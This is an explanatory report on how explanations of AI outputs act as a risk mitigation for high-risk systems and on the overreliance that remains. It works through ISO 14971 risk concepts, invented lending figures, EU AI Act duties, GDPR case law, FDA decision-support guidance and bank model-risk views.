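# Explanations as a risk mitigation for high-risk AI, and the overreliance that remains

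## What does it mean to use an explanation to reduce risk?

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output is information about why the system produced it. For example, a loan officer may see that a short credit history counted most towards a recommendation to refuse an applicant, and a radiologist may see colour over the areas of a chest X-ray that most affected the system's diagnosis. An AI system is "high-risk" if its errors can damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Laws, technical standards and companies list explanations among the measures that make such a system acceptable to use. The reasoning is that someone who can see why the system produced an output can catch its mistakes. Yet people often accept wrong outputs that come with explanations, so an organisation that relies on explanations for safety needs to know how much risk they remove and how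 much remains.

### Hazard, harm and residual risk

Medical device makers have a well-developed vocabulary for discussing risk, and most of it carries over to AI. It comes from ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for managing the risks of these devices. The white paper *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) presents the main terms with commentary. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as high voltage inside a scanner. A hazardous situation arises when somebody comes within reach of the hazard, for example because a cover has cracked. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. An analyst may calculate that probability by multiplying the chance that the hazardous situation occurs (P1) by the chance that it then leads to harm (P2).

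The split is optional, but it suits AI systems with an overseer, a person whose job is to check the outputs and who can override them. A wrong output on the overseer's screen is a hazardous situation, and it leads to harm only if the overseer lets it through.

Harm needs a wider meaning than it has in ISO 14971, where it means injury to health or damage to property or the environment. An applicant whom a lender wrongly turns away may suffer none of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, includes material and non-material harm to people's rights and freedoms in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025). In the guidance, risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, graded in words on a grid. An unlikely harm of the gravest kind rates "very high" on that grid, the same as a very likely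 harm of equal severity.

A mitigation is a measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe; ISO standards call it a control. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable. ISO (2019) requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for that judgement but lets them decide what levels are acceptable. Manufacturers should include the criteria in their initial plan, which helps keep the later evaluation objective. If the residual risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer adds measures and judges again. If further measures are not practicable, the manufacturer may weigh the residual risk against the device's benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must modify the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it. ISO defines "safety" as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a device that counts as safe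 can still harm people.

Risk has a second official meaning, which can mislead AI teams. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. In the final draft of its guidance on machine learning in medical devices, ISO (2026) describes that definition as useful for organisational or business risk and keeps the harm-based one for healthcare. A lender could follow ISO 31000 with only its own objectives, such as profit and reputation, and ignore the harm to applicants it wrongly refuses. The EDPS also works from ISO 31000 but prevents this by setting the objective in advance, requiring that the processing of personal data not impede people's fundamental rights.

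### Where explanations rank among mitigations

ISO 14971 sets an order of preference among mitigations. The manufacturer first tries to design the product so that the hazardous situation cannot occur, for example by eliminating sharp edges or putting live parts out of reach. If that is impossible, the manufacturer adds protection, such as a lead screen against radiation or an alarm that alerts people to a danger in time. The manufacturer turns to information for safety, which means warnings, instructions and training, only when protection does not reduce the risk enough.

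Most explanations fall in this last class. When the loan officer reads that a short credit history counted most, the recommendation is still wrong, and only the officer's attention can stop it from affecting the applicant. Like a warning label beside a live wire, an explanation works only on someone who reads it, whereas a cover over the wire protects a tired technician as well as an alert one.

A bare explanation may not even qualify as the third class, information for safety. Van Vroonhoven separates information for safety, which instructs the user to take or avoid some action, from the disclosure of residual risk, which describes a danger and does not count as a control. "Credit history: strongest factor against" is a description, so it looks more like disclosure unless the lender also teaches its staff what to compare it with and when to overrule the model.

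Some uses of explanations rank higher. A developer who uses an explanation to find and repair a fault in the model has changed the design. A system that automatically held back every recommendation based on a blank field would be closer to a protective measure, because it would no longer depend on the officer noticing the blank.

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer has to verify that each measure, whatever its class, is in place and effective, and check that it introduces no new risks. An explanation can add risk by persuading people of wrong outputs, but the check for new risks is easy to skip because explanations seem harmless. ISO's draft calls for people on the risk team who understand how explainability can affect the use of a device, and gives bias in interpreting the output as an example. An annex to a draft specification on explainability from ISO and the International Electrotechnical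 Commission (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists concerns that include confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion.

A provider, the body that develops the system and puts it on the market, also cannot easily blame an overseer who clicks "accept" without reading the reasons. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". *Recital 65* of the EU AI Act uses the same phrase in its account of risk management. By the two-hundredth case of the day, accepting without reading is highly predictable.

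### Interpretability, explanation and transparency

Frameworks use these three words loosely. The published specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term. The distinctions are still worth keeping, because each word leads a different person to expect something different.

Interpretability is how well people can understand how a model works, either from its design or with tools that inspect it. The EDPS gives the example of a model that estimates the price of a property. The model starts at 100,000, then adds 50 for every square metre, 10,000 for every room, and 30,000 times a score for the postcode. Anyone can follow this model from input to output and find fault with it before it is used. For example, an estate agent might question why an extra 20 square metres adds only 1,000 to the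 price when an extra room adds 10,000.

An explanation concerns an output, and it can accompany a model that nobody can read in this way. The EDPS gives the example of a neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, paired with a separate tool that produces a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered. Other explanations score the inputs, state which change would have altered the result, or take the form of ordinary sentences. ISO's draft for medical devices adds to its definition of explainability that the aim is to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the system's course of action was the best one. A bad decision can therefore be explained clearly. The published guidance (ISO, 2026) excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it does not cover systems that write their own explanations in fluent prose.

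Transparency means giving the people concerned appropriate information about the system as a whole, such as its performance, limitations and data sources. A lender that publishes its model's error rates for different groups is transparent about the model, but it has not explained why any applicant was refused. For the EDPS, transparency is specifically the duty to give meaningful information to the people whose data the system processes, and an organisation can fail in that duty even if it understands its own model perfectly.

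The ISO/IEC draft accepts two kinds of explanation. One identifies causes that affected the system's decision. The other, a justification, gives information sufficient to choose that decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" actually at work. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and the screen shows that the applicant's debts exceed the lender's limit. If the debts do exceed the limit, the screen shows a sound justification but not the actual cause of the refusal. The two kinds of explanation are not equally useful to everyone.

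### Four recipients, four chains of events

ISO/IEC list about a dozen kinds of stakeholder with an interest in explanations, from data providers to regulators. Four of them show the main ways an explanation could reduce harm. The cases below are invented and all concern the same lender.

A developer looks for faults in the model. Explanations for a batch of test cases show that the model marks many applicants down for a monthly income of zero. The developer traces these cases to one branch that left the income field blank, which the software stored as a zero. The developer then repairs the data, retrains the model and tests it again. The error rate falls for all later applicants, whether or not anybody looks at an explanation again, and this lowers what ISO 14971 calls P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs.

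An overseer reviews a single case, perhaps in a few minutes. An explanation can prevent harm here only if it contains some sign of the error and the overseer reads it and recognises the sign. The overseer also needs the time and authority to overrule the model, and has to reach a better decision than the model did. If any of these conditions fails, the explanation prevents no harm in that case, and all of them have to be met again in the next. Preventing harm this way lowers P2 but doesn't change P1.

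An affected person usually learns the reasons after the decision. For example, a refused loan applicant reads that an unpaid debt counted most against her. She knows that she paid it two years ago, so she sends the receipt, and someone at the lender with the power to reverse the decision reviews it and does so. The explanation has shortened the harm, which lowers its severity more than its likelihood. It helps only people who understand the reasons and are persistent enough to object, and only if the lender has a working procedure for objections.

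An auditor who reviews several thousand explanations of loan decisions may see that postcode weighs heavily in refusals across one district, whose residents mostly belong to one ethnic minority. A single explanation would tell the auditor little, and a loan officer working case by case would be unlikely to notice the pattern. The lender or a regulator then has to act on the auditor's report. That action benefits later applicants, but it helps those already refused only if the lender reopens their files.

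The developer and the auditor need faithful explanations, meaning ones that reflect what actually determined the model's outputs. If the postcode drives the refusals but the explanations cite debts, the developer fixes the wrong thing and the auditor finds no pattern. The affected person would likewise contest a ground the model did not rely on. An overseer can sometimes do without faithfulness. If the explanation points to a payslip that settles the matter, the overseer can check the payslip without knowing how the model reached its answer. Evidence that an explanation helps one recipient is therefore weak evidence that it helps another.

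### Reliance, and an example in figures

Most claims about human oversight depend on the overseer's chain. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) classify a person's responses by whether the AI was right and whether the person went along with it. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues speak of "correcting" a wrong output, which is more demanding than rejecting it, because an overseer can reject a bad recommendation and then make another bad decision. They report that overreliance is more common than underreliance in experiments.

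Automation bias, a person's tendency to defer to automated suggestions, is one cause of overreliance. The two are easy to confuse, but overreliance is an outcome, which a lender can count if it knows which outputs were wrong. It can also occur without automation bias, as when an overseer checks a recommendation carefully, finds no problem in the file, and accepts an output that later proves wrong.

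The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and it gives the overseer's part in the risk a number. All the figures that follow are invented. A lender's model makes 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. If the overseers accept 60% of the wrong ones, 600 bad decisions follow. An explanation that lowers the rate to 50% prevents 100 of them. One that raises it to 70% adds 100. In general:

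expected harm = number of outputs × error rate × overreliance rate × harm per error

At an average harm of €2,000 per bad decision, the lender's initial risk is 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × €2,000, or €1.2 million a year. The helpful explanation reduces this to €1 million, which is the residual risk the lender still has to judge acceptable or not. The €2,000 should include what applicants lose, because a lender that counts only its own bad debts will record very little harm from wrongly refusing applicants.

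The formula also gives some support to the order of preference in ISO 14971. If a developer halves the error rate from 10% to 5% and overseers still accept 60% of wrong outputs, bad decisions fall from 600 to 300. To get the same result from explanations alone, the overreliance rate would have to fall from 60% to 30%.

Two simplifications in the formula can make an explanation seem to reduce risk more than it does. The formula uses an average harm per error, so it overstates the reduction in harm if overseers mostly catch mistakes on small loans. It also treats every AI error that the overseer rejects as harmless, which is true only if the overseer's own decision is right.

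A larger omission is the other 9,000 recommendations, the right ones. Rejecting them costs something too: a sound applicant goes without a loan, or a risky one gets it. If the overseers reject 5% of the right recommendations, that is 450 good outputs lost, more than the 400 wrong ones they stop. By a simple count of correct decisions, this lender would do slightly better to accept everything the model recommends. Oversight pays here only if a wrong output that gets through does more damage than a right one that gets rejected. That may well be so, but the lender has to establish it. A fuller formula has two terms:

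expected cost = number of outputs × [(error rate × overreliance rate × harm per accepted error) + ((1 − error rate) × underreliance rate × cost per rejected good output)]

The underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that people reject. Because right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one in this example, a rise of one percentage point in underreliance affects 90 applications, while a fall of one point in overreliance affects only 10. Measures that make people more critical can easily change both rates. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with cognitive forcing, an interface design that makes people think before they can accept an output, in which people relied less on both wrong and right predictions. Suppose the lender's explanation has a similar effect, lowering overreliance from 60% to 50% and raising underreliance from 5% to 7%. It prevents 100 bad decisions,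 which saves €200,000, but people reject another 180 right outputs. If each of those rejections costs more than about €1,100, the lender and its applicants were better off without the explanation.

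## What does the EU AI Act expect explanations to do?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties apply to two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, education and asylum decisions. Annex I includes AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which can include medical devices that read X-rays.

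The Act expects explanations to help an overseer catch a wrong output before it does damage, and to help an affected person contest a decision afterwards. The provider must give the deployer a system whose outputs people can interpret and oversee, with instructions for using it. The deployer must appoint capable overseers and owes the affected person an explanation of the decision. The Act gives that person no right to an explanation from the provider, even though the provider usually knows the model best.

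### Acceptable residual risk

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of a high-risk AI system. The provider must ensure that the residual risk, for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". To achieve this, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", apply mitigation and control measures to risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information that Article 13 requires, plus training where appropriate.

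This is close to the order of preference in ISO 14971, except that the Act always requires a provider to supply the information, even if good design has already removed most of the risk. Explanations count mainly as information, but a provider might also class an explanation panel as a control measure, because the Act treats interpretation tools as part of human oversight. In either case, the panel is not a substitute for a feasible improvement to the model.

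The Act does not define "acceptable". The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have made providers eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Legislators dropped that phrase, and lawyers disagree about which standard now applies. Some think the change allows cost-benefit analysis, in which a provider must take a precaution only if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost. Others favour a standard from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the provider keeps reducing risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. A stricter reading is also possible, since the Act's phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost.

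Suppose a better model would prevent half of the €1.2 million of harm that the invented lender's model causes each year, but would cost the provider €900,000 a year. On the cost-benefit reading, the provider can keep the weaker model and look for something cheaper, such as explanations. On the engineering standard, it probably has to build the better model, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The 2021 draft would have required the better model, and the final text does too if "technically feasible" means only that engineers can build it.

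Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can point to the deleted phrase and to the Act's aim of supporting innovation. But the final text also omits an explicit test of reasonableness that the European Parliament proposed for this paragraph, which counts against them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) traces a deeper difficulty to the Act's combination of product safety law and fundamental rights law. Product safety law assumes that people can measure harm and compare it with a baseline of acceptable risk. Fundamental rights law works through proportionality and aims at the greatest possible protection of the individual. An average of €2,000 per bad decision fits the product safety approach, but it poorly describes what happens to someone whom a lender refuses because of her ethnicity. The deletion shows that legislators did not want risk reduction regardless of cost,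 but not that they wanted providers to trade off rights against engineering budgets.

In most cases, the provider is the first to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Within Annex III, only biometric systems currently need an outside body's assessment before sale, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. The provider of a credit model therefore makes this judgement itself, and an authority that disagrees will usually do so after the model is in use.

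### What the provider owes the deployer and the overseer

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be designed to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and help deployers interpret that output. The instructions must also describe the technical measures for human oversight that make outputs easier to interpret.

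The words "where applicable" make the requirement flexible, and nothing in the article obliges every high-risk system to explain every output. Interpreting an output can also mean knowing what it stands for, without knowing why the model produced it. For example, if the instructions tell a lender that 8 in 100 applicants with a score of 620 later defaulted, a loan officer can interpret that score without knowing why a particular applicant received it. A provider could argue that a table of such default rates, together with honest accuracy figures, satisfies the article.

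The item on foreseeable misuse may matter more for reliance than the items on explaining outputs. If a provider finds in its own tests that loan officers accept most of the model's wrong refusals, that is a foreseeable circumstance that may lead to risks. On a natural reading, the finding belongs in the instructions, where the lender will see it, as well as in the technical documentation the provider keeps for the authorities.

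Article 14 deals with the overseers. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. Oversight is aimed particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so an overseer with an explanation is working on risk that design has already failed to remove. The provider must deliver the system in such a way that overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

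- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

Explanations appear in this list only through the interpretation tools, which are given as an example. The provider must make it possible for overseers to do everything on the list. Whether they do so depends largely on the deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

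For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The Act has no comparable rule for loan officers or radiologists. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

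*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, splits Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 requirements. Four raters sorted them and found that 27 address a risk specific to AI, 40 prescribe a process and 20 call for documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9 are about process, and 14 of the 16 in Article 13 are about documents, while 8 of the 12 in Article 14 address AI-specific risks. The figure of 27 is approximate, because the raters came from one institution, had similar training and agreed least on which requirements belonged in that category.

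Schnitzer and colleagues derived 40 sources of risk from the same text and present them as the minimum a provider has to consider. They list automation bias and output that lacks interpretability as separate problems, but an explanation meant to make output interpretable can worsen automation bias. Article 9(4) requires providers to give due consideration to the "effects and possible interaction" of the Act's requirements when they apply them together. A provider that adds explanations to satisfy Article 13 without examining how they affect reliance has arguably neglected that duty.

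### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act is too weak on automation bias. It is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the Act expressly requires only that providers enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify. A line on the login screen warning loan officers that people tend to trust computers too much would then be enough.

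Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least that it should not fall on the provider alone. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability for the outcome, and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the lender, as deployer, controls most of the rest. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read it together with Article 14, so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control.

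Awareness of automation bias is also hard to enforce, because it is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely proves that the bias caused it. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would be too expensive for most legal proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told about the bias or check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

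Sometimes nobody can determine whether an output the overseer accepted was wrong. In an example from earlier research, a provider sets a fairness threshold that requires a hiring system to select candidates from any group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the output fails the provider's test. The employer's overseer may still judge the output fair, and the provider's threshold need not match EU discrimination law.

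The duty does not apply to an Annex III system if the provider decides, by its own assessment, that the system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still defer to such a system. For example, a loan officer who has already made a decision can change it when the software disagrees. The criteria for the exemption do not take automation bias into account, although the Act addresses it elsewhere.

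Much of the defence of the Act comes from the same paper. The science of how people work with AI is unsettled, and a remedy written into the statute in 2024 would be hard to revise. A direct order to reduce automation bias could also push overseers into underreliance. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a warning alone would not comply, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. If awareness does not make oversight effective, they think the provider has to use methods that do. They propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research, which experts can update without new legislation.

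Article 9 strengthens the defence because overreliance is foreseeable, and providers have to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse. They must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set in advance. The Act does not require a threshold for the share of wrong outputs that overseers accept, but a provider could set one, and a regulator could reasonably ask a provider without one to explain why.

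This defence works better for providers than for deployers. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a lender makes each officer clear two hundred applications a day, the provider can say that it isn't responsible for managing the risk from the quota. That leaves Article 26, which refers only in general terms to "necessary support". The 2026 amendment has also loosened a related duty on staff training. Providers and deployers once had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

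### Explanations for contesting a decision

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure or systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a product under Annex I. It therefore covers a refused loan applicant but generally not a patient whose X-ray a medical device misread.

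The right is also a fallback, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, treats Article 86 as secondary to this older right. Article 86 adds to it by covering decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI output, whereas the GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

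In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final decision draws heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a company can meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still be taking automated decisions under the GDPR. Overreliance therefore creates a legal risk for the lender, because if its officers accept nearly every score without scrutiny, their presence may not count as human involvement.

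On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. An Austrian court then found that the agency had not disclosed enough. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, the city of Vienna refused, saying the agency had already met its obligation. The Vienna administrative court then asked the Court of Justice what the agency was obliged to disclose.

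The Court held that the agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step in the calculation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, for example "with €200 more monthly income, the agency would have rated you creditworthy". If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give them to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. National law cannot decide this in advance by excluding access as a rule.

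The word "actually" in the Court's ruling excludes any justification that played no part in the result, however sound it is. The standard also depends on what the recipient can use, because the Court tied the right to information to the right to express one's point of view and challenge an automated decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that explanations under Article 86 must likewise enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. It is still unclear whether courts will apply the whole GDPR standard to the AI Act.

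An explanation can serve this purpose well but do little to help an overseer catch errors. An applicant who reads the sentence about €200 more income knows what she earns, so if the lender has recorded too little, she can see the mistake at once and send a payslip. The loan officer sees the same sentence and the same wrong figure, but learns only where the threshold lies. She would still have to check the payslip to find the mistake, and the sentence gives her no reason to check this file in particular.

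Contesting decisions also corrects a different set of mistakes. People complain about refusals but rarely about approvals, so complaints will not reveal bad loans that the model wrongly recommended. A lender could answer every request for an explanation properly while its officers accepted every wrong output from the model.

### Dates, standards and guidelines

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them a few days beforehand because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products under Annex I.

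A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption applies to the type and model, so a lender could buy a credit model in 2029 that the provider first sold in 2027, and the provider would owe the lender no instructions under Article 13 as long as the design had not changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

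Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in another chapter, and the amendment did not change its starting date. The right formally applies from 2 August 2026, as the *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from Austria's social affairs ministry told consumers. Its practical value before December 2027 is doubtful, because it covers high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have not taken effect. The exemption for older systems weakens it further. Someone whom a lender refuses today has a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

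Providers are also waiting for harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. Providers can use these standards to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission announced the first one for high-risk AI, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work.

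The standards directly relevant to explanations are further behind. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent their draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to their national members for comment in May 2026. Their draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has also gone out for comment. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286 as published but both of these drafts as still under development. Until they are final, a provider has no agreed European specification for what an overseer must be able to interpret or for how to deal with automation bias.

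CEN and CENELEC have shortened the process to make up time. Under the exceptional procedure in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in the consultation can skip the formal vote, and the drafting committee deals with the comments in the next version. If the draft on human oversight takes this route, its first edition could appear with known objections unanswered. Separately, in November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

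The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and 26, which include everything the Act requires of overseers and their tools. The 2026 amendment sets no date for these guidelines, though it sets a date of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on fitting the Act's risk management into the procedures that product makers already follow under sector law.

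## What do medical, financial and general risk frameworks ask of explanations?

The AI Act makes providing explanations one of many duties. US medical law gives explanations more weight, because software that lets clinicians check the basis of its recommendations can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Bank supervisors mostly see explanations as a tool for the specialists who test a bank's models, and the EDPS regards a system that nobody can explain as a risk in itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for all sectors that includes explainability among several qualities of a trustworthy system.

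### Medicine: explanations that take software out of regulation

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

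1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

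The radiologist's system in the earlier examples does not meet the criterion on images. A model that analyzes chest X-rays is a device, no matter how clear its heatmaps are. Software that gives its recommendations to patients instead of professionals is also a device.

The independent-review criterion shifts the job of checking from the regulator to clinicians. If clinicians accept a wrong recommendation because its explanation is plausible, they cannot rely on an FDA assessment of the software, because exempt software does not need one. The statute also requires only that the developer intend the software to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, so software can qualify for the exemption even if few clinicians do so.

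The FDA recommends what information developers should disclose to meet this criterion. One of its examples is software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, based on practice guidelines. The developer should state the software's purpose, which professionals should use it and for which patients. The developer should also identify the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be. Finally, the developer should describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a kidney specialist can judge whether the software is likely to work for her own patients.

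All of this describes the software as a whole, so it is transparency in the sense used earlier. Only the last recommended disclosure concerns the individual patient. The output should show relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown or unexpected, such as missing or corrupted data. The FDA adds that it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example which guideline criteria the patient met. A developer could provide all this without scoring how much each input contributed. A note that the latest potassium result is missing may well be more useful for catching errors than a ranking of factors, because the specialist then knows exactly what to check.

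Developers should describe the basis of a recommendation even when it is complex or commercially secret. To avoid overloading the clinician, they should put the information that matters most for the decision first and make further detail available. These are recommendations, and a developer may choose another approach that meets the statutory criterion.

### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet the independent-review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review. It defines automation bias as a propensity to over-rely on automated suggestions. The definition covers errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt them. Urgency makes the bias worse because the clinician cannot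 adequately consider other information.

An explanation can at best help with errors of commission. If software fails to warn a doctor about a drug interaction, there is no warning to explain, and the doctor has no reason to look for a mistake.

The FDA's examples show that enforcement can depend on timing. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It regulates the same software if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The agency also does not intend to enforce the rules against software that directs patients with chronic low back pain to one care pathway, but it does for software that directs patients with acute back pain after an injury in the same way.

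The test is how urgent the decision is, not how long the clinician has to make it. In the kidney example, the FDA describes a professional who is "expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines. But a specialist with a full waiting room may have two minutes for a decision that could medically wait a week. The conditions that make automation bias worse in an emergency would then exist in an ordinary clinic, where the exemption still applies.

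The previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter. It excluded from the exemption software that gave a specific diagnosis, treatment or risk score, and software for time-critical decisions. The FDA then considered time pressure under the criterion on supporting recommendations, but now considers it under the independent-review criterion. It still holds that a specific output or directive does not count as supporting a professional's decision. However, it will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Software may therefore recommend one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

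This change makes the explanation more important. A doctor who has to choose from a list of antibiotics may think about the patient while choosing, but can simply accept a single recommendation. In several examples, the FDA specifies that the professional should review, revise and finalise the output, but when the screen shows only one recommendation, the information beside it is the main thing that could prompt a review.

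### Finance: explainability against performance

Banks have long had to manage "model risk", the risk of losses and bad decisions from wrong or misused models. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, examines how supervisors should deal with AI models that are hard to explain. The paper, which presents its authors' own views, expresses limited faith in the available explanation techniques, which can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading.

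Only a few national authorities have issued specific guidance on model risk, and it tends to focus on models that banks use for regulatory purposes. Much of it does not mention explainability, but its rules on governance, documentation, validation and independent review implicitly require it, because a bank can hardly document or validate a model its staff do not understand. *Managing explanations* therefore predicts that banks will have trouble complying when they use complex AI models, especially models bought from someone else.

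The paper proposes that supervisors may need to accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided banks assess the risks properly and add safeguards. The invented lender's complex model is wrong in 10% of 10,000 cases a year, and overseers accept 60% of those wrong outputs, which leads to 600 bad decisions. If a simpler model that anyone can read were wrong in 12% of cases and overseers still accepted 60% of its wrong outputs, there would be 720 bad decisions. The simpler model would match the complex one only if its readability reduced the overreliance rate to 50%. If underreliance stays the same, the lender should prefer the simpler model only if it has grounds to expect at least that improvement, or if it needs a readable model for another reason, such as answering complaints.

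*Managing explanations* suggests two safeguards for models that calculate regulatory capital, the money a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could restrict complex models to certain risk categories and exposures, or set an output floor. Suppose a standard formula requires €100 million of capital for a portfolio and the floor is 70% of that. If the bank's complex model calculates €40 million, the bank must still hold €70 million. The floor limits the damage from a wrong output even if nobody understands the model or notices the error. It resembles a protective measure, which ranks above an explanation in the ISO 14971 order of preference.

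A capital floor does not protect an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses. The nearest equivalent for lending would be to restrict how the model is used. For example, a lender could let the model approve applications but leave every refusal to an officer who has not seen the model's score.

### Model-risk rules in the US, the UK and Singapore

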